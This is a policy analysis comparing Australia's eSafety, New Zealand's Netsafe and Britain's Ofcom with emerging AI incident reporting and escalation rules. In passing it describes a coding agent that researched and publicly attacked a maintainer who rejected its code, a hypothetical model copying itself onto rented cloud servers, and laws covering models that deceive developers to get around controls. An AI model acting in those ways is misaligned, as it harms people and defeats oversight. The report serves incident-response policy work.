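# What online-harm regulators show about building the capacity to respond to AI incidents

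## Three kinds of online-harm regulator, and what an AI incident is

An online-harm regulator is a body with a public mandate to deal with harm done through websites, apps and messaging services. Typical cases are bullying, threats, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Australia set up the first government agency of this kind in 2015. New Zealand passed its Harmful Digital Communications Act in the same year, and the United Kingdom gave the task to its communications regulator, Ofcom, in the Online Safety Act 2023. In all three countries, when someone is harmed through technology run by a private company, often a foreign one, a public body has to learn of the harm, decide whether to act and get the company to stop it.

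Governments now expect the same problem with artificial intelligence, and few have anyone ready to handle it. China moved early, listing AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to The Strategist, an Australian security-policy site. In the United States, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the standards agency NIST, was still "sketching the problem space" in May 2026. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, states in a heading that response capacity "exists on paper only". Anyone who wants to build an AI incident responder, meaning a public body that receives reports of AI incidents and gets the harm stopped, has few examples to copy within the field. Online-harm regulators are among the most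 similar bodies outside it.

### eSafety, Netsafe and Ofcom

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, usually just "eSafety", rules on individual pieces of material. The Commissioner is an independent statutory office holder, which means that an Act of Parliament creates the post and gives it its powers. The staff come from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, as ACMA and eSafety's *Annual report 2024–25* explains. Under the Online Safety Act 2021 eSafety runs four complaint schemes:

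- child cyberbullying, for material that targets an Australian child
- adult cyber abuse, for material that targets an Australian adult
- image-based abuse, for intimate images that someone shares without the subject's consent
- online content, for illegal and restricted material such as child sexual abuse or terrorist content

eSafety can respond to a complaint with tools of different strength. The mildest is a complaint notification, which tells a platform about the material but does not oblige the platform to act. A service provider notification is a formal written notice under the Act, but it does not order removal either. A removal notice requires the platform to take the material down within a set time. If the company defies the notice, eSafety can issue a modest fine itself or ask the Federal Court for a larger civil penalty. An end-user notice goes to the person who posted the material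 and can require them to delete it, stop or apologise. Figures on the cyberbullying scheme that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law list end-user notices separately.

Besides handling complaints, eSafety enforces industry codes and Australia's minimum age for social media, and it can require companies to report on their safety measures. It can also restrict access to material that shows abhorrent violence during what the law calls an online crisis event. ACMA's *Australian Communications and Media Authority corporate plan 2026–27* (2026) lists this power separately from the four schemes.

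New Zealand's Netsafe has none of these powers. It is a charity that predates the law it works under, the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015. Since 2016 it has been the Act's "approved agency", the body the government appoints to take complaints. Staff compare each complaint with the Act's ten communication principles. For example, a digital communication should not threaten or harass someone, make false allegations about them or disclose sensitive personal facts about them. Netsafe then advises the complainant and tries to persuade the platform or the author to take the material down. If that fails, the complainant can apply to the District Court, which can order removal.

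According to Netsafe's *Year in Review* for the twelve months to June 2025, 95% of these complaints ended without the complainant seeking a court order. Netsafe counts all of them as resolved, which is generous because some people may have given up, but the figure still shows how much the system relies on persuasion.

Ofcom judges whether a company's systems meet its duties under British law. Companies must assess the risk that people in the UK will meet illegal content on their service, take appropriate steps to prevent this, and remove such content swiftly once they know of it. When Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into the platform X in January, it said, "we do not tell platforms which specific posts or accounts to take down." The platform is responsible for deciding whether a given post breaks the law.

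The scale helps to explain the choice, because Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies, according to its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026). Ofcom can compel a company to hand over information, carry out audits and interviews, and bring in an independent expert to examine a particular problem. If it finds a breach, it must first send the company a provisional decision and consider the reply. It can then require specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court for business disruption measures, which are orders that cut a service off from payment providers, advertisers or UK internet access.

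The three regulators would each treat a fake nude image of a real woman differently. In Australia she complains to eSafety, which can order the platform to delete it. In New Zealand she complains to Netsafe, which asks the platform to delete it, and she can go to court if the platform refuses. In Britain she reports it to the platform. She can also tell Ofcom, which will not settle her case but treats her report as evidence about whether the platform's defences work.

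| | eSafety (Australia) | Netsafe (New Zealand) | Ofcom (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent statutory commissioner | Charity with a government appointment | Statutory communications regulator |
| Who may complain | The person targeted or someone acting for them; any resident, about illegal content | The person harmed or someone acting for them | Anyone may send information, but Ofcom does not settle individual complaints |
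| What it can order | Removal of specific material | Nothing; the District Court can order removal | Changes to a company's systems, but not removal of specific posts |
| Who decides penalties | The Federal Court; eSafety for smaller fines | The courts | Ofcom for fines; a court for business disruption measures |

These forms can change. Australia is moving towards the British one. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* describes a proposal for an overarching duty of care, with risk assessments and audits, alongside eSafety's existing removal powers. If it passes, one agency will both order the removal of individual pieces of content and judge whole systems, which neither eSafety nor Ofcom fully does today.

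### What counts as an AI incident

In the plainest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Such events can have very little in common. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of escalation rules on ten cases, three of which show how much incidents vary.

An AI incident can involve a public product that makes harmful material, a model that helps an attacker, or a system that takes the harmful step itself. Thousands of uncoordinated users used the image feature of Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised pictures of real people, including minors, at a peak of roughly 6,700 images an hour. A group with links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.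 An AI coding agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, offered a change to a software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and attacked him in public. Gomez and colleagues list both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified, so it is hard to say what authority the agent had, but attacking a reviewer is not an expected part of submitting code.

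In a hypothetical example of the fourth kind, someone breaks into a developer's systems and copies a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody has been harmed yet, but whoever has the copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Whether that theft is an "incident" depends on whose definition one uses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

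- The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes alleged harms and "near harm" events.
- The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries whose definition many others build on, requires that harm has occurred. It lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.
- The EU AI Act's "serious incident" also turns on actual harm, and sets a higher bar for most of it, such as death or serious harm to health.
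- California's SB 53 covers a stolen model only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Its "critical safety incident" does, however, include a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, with no injury needed.

Under the wording of the EU Act and SB 53, a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody so far falls outside the definition. Gomez and colleagues think this is a mistake, and would treat stolen weights as grounds for immediate escalation. They borrow the idea from public health, where international rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The argument seems right for a body that has to respond, because by the time stolen weights cause visible harm, the best time to act has passed. It is weaker for a body that only compiles statistics, because a broad definition would mainly add noise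 to its data.

Besides near misses, the experts at The Future Society's meeting disagreed over whether deliberate misuse of a working system should count as an AI incident, as malfunctions do, and whether slow, diffuse effects such as job losses should. The question about misuse would seem odd to an online-harm regulator, because nearly everything it handles is the misuse of a service that works as designed.

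### Incidents, emergencies and crises

Recent writing on AI also separates incidents from emergencies and crises. Gomez and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2025 explainer by Nguyen of The Future Society, which argues that governments should prepare for AI crises in particular. The boundaries are still loose, but the usual definitions from emergency planning fit AI well enough. An incident is an event that the responsible body can handle through its normal routines. In an emergency, serious harm is under way or close, and the normal routines are too slow. A crisis is more than any one agency can handle and needs an exceptional response from government as a whole.

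Severity only partly determines how far an event moves up this scale. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that how people describe an event affects whether they see it as an isolated failure or a larger threat. Authors also start the scale at different points. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), on AI systems that escape human control, begins with "deviation", which includes events that cause only some harm or inconvenience. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, begin with damage at national scale and go up to human extinction.

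Online-harm regulators spend nearly all their time on incidents, the lowest level. eSafety's power over violent material in an online crisis is an exception, but even then its task is to stop people seeing the material.

### Why the comparison is worth making, and where it may fail

These agencies offer lessons for responding to AI incidents because they face two of the same problems. Many of the services that eSafety regulates, like the large AI developers, operate from overseas and are subject first to other countries' laws. Harm from these services, like harm from AI products, also spreads across platforms and borders faster than a formal investigation can move.

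The agencies also know how to take reports from the public, which is needed for AI incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in commercial services, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a member of the public would be first to notice a dangerous model. The public would not notice some events at all, and Gomez and colleagues argue that the early signs of most kinds of AI incident are visible almost only to the developer, who has the least reason to report them.

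These agencies are already dealing with AI harms, too. Netsafe describes a teacher who reported that a student had used AI to make naked images of classmates. eSafety (2026) examined AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, and found that two of the services, Chub AI and Nomi, had not tested all their models for potential misuse. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, published in draft in September, would give eSafety the power to have apps and websites removed if their main purpose is to generate fake nudes, so its removal powers would cover the tools as well as the images.

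The main doubt is that these agencies mostly deal with content, and an AI incident may involve none. A fake nude has a web address and can be deleted, but stolen model weights may sit on a server that nobody has found, and there may be no post to take down when an agent breaks into a computer system. eSafety defines its field more widely, as harm from "content, conduct, or contact". Its corporate plan for 2026–27 says that agentic AI shifts attention from individual users to "broader system-level issues", but the plan creates no new powers. Ofcom's approach looks more promising because it can judge a company's systems without a harmful post. But its duties apply to online services and the content people meet there, and an unreleased model is not such a service.

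Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful test, which is to imagine that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats such events as a matter for emergency planning, which is quite different from complaint handling.

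A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues provides a little evidence on how wide the gap is. They rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less ready for loss of control, where some scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The team rated only a fifth of its full list, each item at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. If the pattern is real, the online-harm approach should carry over best to incidents like the Grok images and least well to an AI model running where nobody meant it to.

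## Getting reports in: who may report, who must, and how many come

eSafety, Netsafe and Ofcom rely heavily on voluntary reports from the public. AI laws, by contrast, mostly require a small number of developers to report and give everyone else few ways to do so. The online-harm agencies' caseloads suggest what an AI incident responder would gain by accepting reports from the public, and how much work those reports would create.

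### How many reports the three agencies receive

Between July 2021 and December 2025, eSafety received 124,909 complaints across its four schemes. The yearly figures below come from the table eSafety released under freedom of information law.

| Complaints received | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child cyberbullying | 1,542 | 1,970 | 2,854 | 3,406 | 1,801 |
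| Intimate images | 4,589 | 9,765 | 7,570 | 6,279 | 3,930 |
| Adult cyber abuse | 2,155 | 2,644 | 3,263 | 3,642 | 2,666 |
| Illegal and restricted content | 6,970 | 11,619 | 13,796 | 19,800 | 14,648 |
| All four schemes | 15,256 | 25,998 | 27,483 | 33,127 | 23,045 |

The yearly number of complaints more than doubled in three years. At the pace of late 2025, a full year would bring about 46,000. Complaints about illegal content account for most of the growth. Complaints about intimate images fell by about a third in the two years after their 2022–23 peak, so the total doesn't reliably show the trend for any one harm.

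Published counts can differ even for a single scheme. A second release, from eSafety (2026), puts adult abuse complaints in 2021–22 at 1,243, while the table has 2,155. The two also differ slightly for 2023–24 and agree for the other years. Adult complaints rose by about 70% in three years according to the table, but nearly tripled according to the second release.

Netsafe's caseload is smaller and more mixed. In the year to June 2025 it received 26,105 reports, of which 14,407 concerned scams. Only 6,404, about a quarter, met the thresholds of the Harmful Digital Communications Act, under which Netsafe handles complaints. In the Act's first year, 600 people sought its help under the law, according to Netsafe's *AI fake nudes, sextortion and scams surge to record highs* (2025). Growth has slowed since that tenfold rise, and the latest annual increase was 2%. Netsafe's *Quarterly Results*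 (2026) give 6,977 reports for January to March 2026, including 3,731 about scams and 1,974 about personal harm. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 7% higher than in the year to June 2025.

Ofcom hears from far fewer people, although anyone can use its online complaints portal. *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply from Ofcom, gives a total of 5,788 complaints about online safety from 1 March 2025 to 22 June 2026, or about 370 a month. The number is rising fast from a low base. Ofcom reported 2,036 complaints in the three years to September 2024, or under 60 a month, and 1,524 in the twelve months to spring 2025.

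In late 2025, Australia's eSafety received about ten times as many complaints a month as Ofcom received about online safety, although Britain has more than twice as many people. The most likely reason is that a complaint to eSafety can get something taken down. Ofcom has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety, but it assesses every complaint about television and radio, and its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records 65,968 of those in the year to March 2026. Thousands of viewers may object to one programme, and those complaints amounted to 8,544 cases. Even so, people seem more willing to report when the regulator will deal with their complaint.

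Ofcom uses online complaints as intelligence. It explained in 2024 that its software produces a weekly report, and staff look for themes they might pass to the policy, supervision or enforcement teams. A complaint can become part of the evidence for an investigation but does not start one by itself. Ofcom does not count the complaints that contributed to enforcement because it is "not an Ombudsman service". That reasoning is fair, but without a count Ofcom cannot show how useful public reports are. An AI incident responder should record from the start which reports led to action, because it will have to decide whether the public route is worth its cost.

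### What an open door brings in

Most reports to these agencies come from the people harmed. About 86% of reports to Netsafe come from the person affected, 6% from a parent or guardian, 3% from an educator and less than 0.1% from the police. The people harmed hold evidence that nobody else has, such as a blackmailer's messages in a private chat. eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, and its latest report on what large platforms do to protect users focuses particularly on this harm. A regulator that waited for platforms to volunteer such cases would probably have learned of fewer.

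Complaints about systems can be as useful as complaints about content, because they give direct evidence from users of whether a company's safeguards work. In the breakdown attached to Ofcom's reply, the largest group, 2,430 of the 5,788, concerns a platform's safety and complaint functions. Many of these are about age checks, or about what happened after a user reported something.

It is less clear whether public reports give early warning of a new harm. In response to a request from a member of the public, Ofcom found 7 complaints about deepfakes, revenge porn and the use of AI to undress people for 2024, 17 for 2025 and 11 for the first four weeks of 2026, when sexualised images made with Grok were spreading on X. The rate had risen from about one complaint every three weeks in 2025 to nearly three a week, but this was still very few when Grok was making thousands of sexualised images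 an hour. An analyst watching for this pattern could have spotted it, but one skimming a weekly list of about 85 complaints on every subject might have missed it.

The design of the form makes AI complaints harder to spot. Complainants choose from a series of menus, and the most detailed level of Ofcom's breakdown has more than fifty categories, none of which mentions AI. To count AI complaints, staff have to search the text for words such as "chatbot" and "deepfake". When Ofcom did this in response to a request, it found 234 between November 2023 and May 2026, well under 5% of all complaints. When another requester asked about antisemitism, coordinated behaviour and harm spread by algorithms, Ofcom replied that its case system does not categorise complaints in that detail. An AI incident responder should at least ask which product was involved and search the free text routinely, since forms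 will rarely have a category for a new kind of harm.

### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is work outside the agency's statutory role. More than half of Netsafe's reports concern scams, and its scams helpline has no recurring government funding. In the year to June 2025, Netsafe also came within days of using up its funded annual quota of cases under the Act. An AI incident responder should expect similar out-of-scope reports, because AI users will report wrong answers, billing disputes and lost accounts as well as serious harm.

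eSafety has less trouble with this, perhaps because its four schemes tell people what belongs. It classed about 95% of all complaints as valid. But a valid complaint may still fall short of the statutory threshold. About one in seven valid complaints about intimate images does, and about nineteen in twenty about adult abuse. In the adult scheme, then, staff mostly read valid complaints that the agency has no formal power to act on.

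Reports also arrive in bunches. Rintoul, in *Australia’s internet watchdog receives nearly 100 complaints about harmful content*, describes the complaints that followed the Bondi Beach massacre. These are few compared with the about 3,800 that eSafety receives in an average month, but they concern one event and some are urgent. Ofcom's way of handling broadcasting complaints looks worth copying here. Its staff group them into cases, averaging nearly eight complaints each, so later reports on the same matter go into an existing case.

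Reports from individuals can lack detail. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report AI incidents. The European Commission's draft template asks for a product's database number, serial or batch number and software version, which a company can supply but an ordinary user cannot. A public form could ask only for the product's name, what happened, a screenshot and a date. Sidhu and colleagues mention a proposal to let people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would be easy to adopt.

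Report counts also leave out people who never report. Only 38% of Australians knew of eSafety when prompted in April 2025, nearly ten years after the agency opened. The people who do report are not a representative sample. Netsafe receives more reports than expected from Nelson and fewer from Waikato. YouTube's share of reports is more than 22 percentage points below its share of users, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are over-represented. These differences may partly reflect where harm happens and partly who has heard of Netsafe. Publicity also changes the numbers. In early 2026, Netsafe ran a campaign that reached about a million of New Zealand's 5.3 million people.

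For that reason, a rising caseload does not prove that harm is rising. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report, how many people use the technology, and how often each use does harm. They tried their method on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries described harm to large groups, so the twelve represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. A responder that published only the sixfold rise in reports could badly overstate or understate the size of the problem. It would do better to publish its counts with an estimate of how many people use the product.

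### Who must report under the AI laws

The AI laws avoid most of these drawbacks because they put the duty to report on companies. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and two articles of the EU AI Act. A voluntary EU code of practice adds detail to one of those articles. In the EU rules, a model's "provider" is usually its developer.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
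|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of the most advanced models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | The state | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
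| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Administrative fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
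| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Providers that sign it | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's deadline and penalties are those its governor announced in December 2025. The final text of New York's law adopts California's definition of a reportable incident, so a developer will be able to use one test for both states.

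In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus left the reporting periods alone but added Article 75(1a), under which a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office instead of going through a member state. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats Articles 55 and 73 as binding and in force at the end of July. Article 73 may still produce few reports for a while, because the Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it in November 2025, also delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

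Article 55, which covers the most capable models, is the vaguer of the two because it states no reporting period. Schwab and colleagues argue that such a duty cannot be enforced, because there is no moment at which a company breaches it. That goes a little far, since a court could surely find that a silence of six months was undue. But a developer that waits three weeks could argue that the delay was not undue, which would be no defense if it had missed a fixed deadline. For companies that sign it, the code of practice sets staged deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

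### What the rest of the world requires

Schwab and colleagues mapped incident-reporting provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer, so the United States and China are left out. In each, they looked for a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty to report, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only three include both a time limit and a consequence, and 19 include no consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

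Australia and the United Kingdom have 45 and 44 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two each on incident reporting. None of those four binds developers. Australia addresses developers only through guidance. One of the British provisions is in a non-binding template for evaluations, and the other concerns a reporting system that is not yet operating. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Two of the countries with the most experience taking reports from the public therefore have no legal means of making developers report.

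Such countries could add AI to an existing reporting channel, as several have. South Korea's financial supervisor asks financial firms to report AI incidents through the system they already use for other failures. This is quick, and the regulator already knows the firms. But the duty to report still depends on the channel's original criteria, so a serious AI incident may not have to be reported if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. If Australia or Britain handed AI reports to its online-harm regulator, the equivalent mistake would be to require a report only once an incident had produced a harmful post.

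A penalty also gives a company a reason to decide that an event was not reportable. India has kept penalties out of its plans for a national AI incident database to encourage candour, and is the only one of the twenty to treat the lack of a penalty as a design choice. There are no results yet to show whether this works. A sensible compromise would be to punish a company for hiding an incident and be more lenient with one that reports promptly and turns out to have made a mistake.

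### Three routes into an AI incident responder

An AI incident responder could receive reports from developers, the public, or a third group of developers' staff and outside researchers. Each would see a different part of the problem.

Developers see the most, because they hold the logs and test models before release, but they see only their own systems. The developer of an open-weight model may not know what people do with their copies. Signs of trouble may also be scattered among cloud providers and the companies that build products on a model. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one organisation to report on what lies within its own control, and that no law makes anyone responsible for combining the reports. If five developers each saw a minor version of the same failure, nobody would have to connect the five cases. The responder would therefore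 have to combine the reports itself.

The public is the best source of reports about harms like the Grok images, where each victim knows at once that something is wrong, and the worst source for anything inside a developer's network. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents, most of which an outsider would struggle to recognise. This public route can miss its purpose because it doesn't cover the more ordinary harms that people suffer from AI products.

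Staff can see incidents that the company has decided not to report, which neither of the other groups will disclose. Outside researchers can test a released model and compare it with rivals. A few organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, also evaluate models before release under voluntary agreements. They often get days rather than the weeks they would want, and they will miss whatever the developer does not show them.

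Netsafe's work on child sexual abuse material suggests that expert reports are useful because the hardest checking has already been done. In the year to June 2025, Netsafe handled 928 reports of such material. An international network of hotlines, whose analysts had already confirmed that the images were illegal, sent 581 of them, and the public sent the other 347 directly. An AI incident responder could set up a similar arrangement with evaluators and security researchers.

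Britain's experience is a warning against making that route too formal. Since 1 January 2026, organisations that meet set criteria have been able to send Ofcom a "super-complaint" about a wider problem, but it had received none by mid-July. Six months is a short trial, and a good super-complaint takes time to prepare. Still, a responder that wants to hear from a worried engineer or a doctoral student should accept the report and judge the evidence without first asking whether the sender is eligible.

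If a new responder can't require reports from everyone at once, there is a strong case for starting with developers, because only they see the incidents where delay does the most damage. Their duty to report needs a fixed deadline and a penalty for concealment. A confidential reporting route for their staff should open on the same day, because without it the responder would have little way to tell whether a lack of reports meant few incidents or concealment.

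The public route could then be cheaper than a new national helpline. eSafety, Netsafe and Ofcom already have forms, some public recognition and staff who know how to answer distressed callers. They could add a question about AI products and pass on the relevant reports. Forwarding would take some time, and it would work only if the agencies kept AI reports that fall outside their own remits, which their current categories do not encourage. The responder could then compare the public's reports with those from developers. If forty people describe the same failure in a chatbot and its developer has filed nothing, the responder would know to call that developer first.

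## Deciding which reports to act on: thresholds and triage

An agency that takes reports from the public needs a rule for when it may use its formal powers, and another for which reports its staff handle first. eSafety uses a statutory threshold for its powers and triage for the order of work. Both offer lessons for AI, where the legal tests are newer and nobody has much experience applying them.

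### How much a legal test filters out

Each of eSafety's schemes has its own legal test, and pass rates differ widely. The percentages below come from counts that eSafety released under freedom of information law.

| Valid complaints that met the threshold | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 87% | 93% | 83% | 82% (4,636 of 5,655) | 76% |
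| Child cyberbullying | 48% | 53% | 53% | 44% (1,389 of 3,173) | 29% |
| Adult cyber abuse | 4% | 9% | 5% | 4% (123 of 3,407) | 3% |

The annual report by ACMA and eSafety gives a pass rate of about 10% for adult abuse complaints in 2024–25, but the rate calculated from the released counts is under 4%. Including invalid complaints would widen the gap. On either figure, at least nine in ten adult complaints fail.

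The wording of the tests probably explains most of the difference between schemes. An intimate image qualifies if someone shared it, or threatened to, without the subject's consent. The complainant usually knows whether that happened, and nobody has to prove how much harm it did. For cyberbullying, an investigator has to judge whether the material was meant to affect a particular Australian child and would be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate them.

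For adults, the investigator must establish an intent to cause serious harm, and mere mental or emotional distress is not enough. An ordinary reasonable person must also find the material offensive, menacing or harassing in all the circumstances. Intent is harder to establish, because a cruel post rarely shows what its author hoped would happen, and the author can always say it was only an insult.

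Most adult complaints also fit the test poorly, because Parliament wrote the adult scheme for rarer and more serious abuse than people usually report. In 2024–25, 37.5% of adult complaints concerned damage to someone's reputation, 20.8% concerned nasty comments or name-calling, and only 2.8% concerned intimidation, according to eSafety's *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act*.

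Parliament set the adult bar high on purpose. ACMA and eSafety say this is because adults are expected to be more resilient. In *Online Safety Act 2021*, a Senate speech about a private bill to lower the bar, Henderson (2026) called the high bar "a conscious safeguard to prevent regulatory overreach". An independent review by Delia Rickard proposed dropping the requirement to show that serious harm was intended. The test would instead be whether the material was probably meant to affect a particular adult and whether a reasonable person would find it menacing, harassing or seriously offensive. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) did not adopt the proposal, on the ground that a wider scheme would probably be "operationally burdensome and counterproductive".

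Rickard's test resembles the one for children, so the child scheme gives a rough idea of the burden it would create. If 44% of valid adult complaints had passed in 2024–25, eSafety would have had about 1,500 to act on instead of 123. The extra work would fall on the later stages, because an investigator already reviews every adult complaint. The strict test therefore saves very little reading and mainly limits what eSafety can do afterwards.

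Some complaints also fail for lack of evidence. A message on Snapchat or Instagram may have disappeared by the time a child's complaint arrives, and many reports contain too little detail to act on. The released figures do not show how much of the fall in the cyberbullying pass rate, to 29% in late 2025, is due to lack of evidence. An AI incident responder would have the same problem with chatbot conversations that a user has deleted, so it should ask the person reporting for a copy in its first reply.

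### Triage by kind of content

The online content scheme shows how an agency can move quickly as complaints increase. Staff sort each complaint by the material's probable class under Australia's classification system. Class 1 is material that would be refused classification, such as child sexual abuse or terrorist propaganda. Class 2 is restricted material, such as high-impact pornography. Staff treat anything that looks like class 1 as a critical investigation and move it to the front of the queue.

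In 2024–25 eSafety finished 6,743 critical investigations, more than 97.5% of them within two business days, against a target of 90%. It did so even though complaints under the scheme rose by 43% that year, covering more than 47,000 web addresses. But the target applies only to critical investigations, so work on class 2 material could have slowed without affecting this figure. eSafety also often deals with foreign material by alerting a hotline or the police, so the material may still be online when an investigation is finished.

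The method is still worth copying because staff can decide what is urgent from the kind of material, without first measuring the harm. An AI incident responder could write a similar list of events that go straight to the front of the queue: the theft of model weights, a model giving real help with a biological weapon, or an AI agent operating outside its developer's control. Checking these reports would take longer, though. An analyst can check a web address by opening it, but confirming that someone has copied a model's weights may take days, so the responder would have to start work before knowing whether the report was true.

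### The triggers in AI law

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Its thresholds are lower for incidents involving stolen models or models that deceive their developers.

The EU AI Act has no such numbers. A "serious incident" is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
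- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that would fall below them despite doing documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims.

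Neither law makes the reporting duty depend on intent, which is sensible. Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion for their own rules because an assessor can rarely determine it when a report first comes in. The adult abuse scheme shows the disadvantage of requiring a regulator to prove intent.

A more important difference is that eSafety applies the test itself, after seeing the complaint, whereas the AI laws leave the developer to decide whether an event meets the threshold. If the developer decides it does not, the authorities may never hear of it. In 2024–25 eSafety had 3,284 valid adult complaints on file that fell short of its threshold, and it could search them for patterns or warn a platform about them. When a developer decides that an event falls short under SB 53, California has no record to search. A high threshold therefore does much more damage in a reporting duty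 than in a complaint scheme.

### Testing a set of rules on ten incidents

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether escalation rules catch the incidents they should. They started from 27 features that rules in AI and in fields such as public health and finance take into account, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

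1. **Causation.** Did an AI system help to cause the event, and how certain is that?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the event, as it may for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single cluster.
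5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the event need more than one country?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted event expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A national body might still have plenty to do about a discarded incident.

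| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a group with Chinese links, using Claude Code | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a cluster |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a cluster |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
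| Russian-linked websites planting disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use excluded |
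| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The Moltbook case supports the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the credentials that let programs use an account. Little harm followed, but an attacker with the same access could have caused a great deal.

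Discarding the school shooting case is harder to accept, at least for a national responder. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. The case may not need international coordination, but a public body responsible for AI incidents would surely want to know why nobody passed the warning on.

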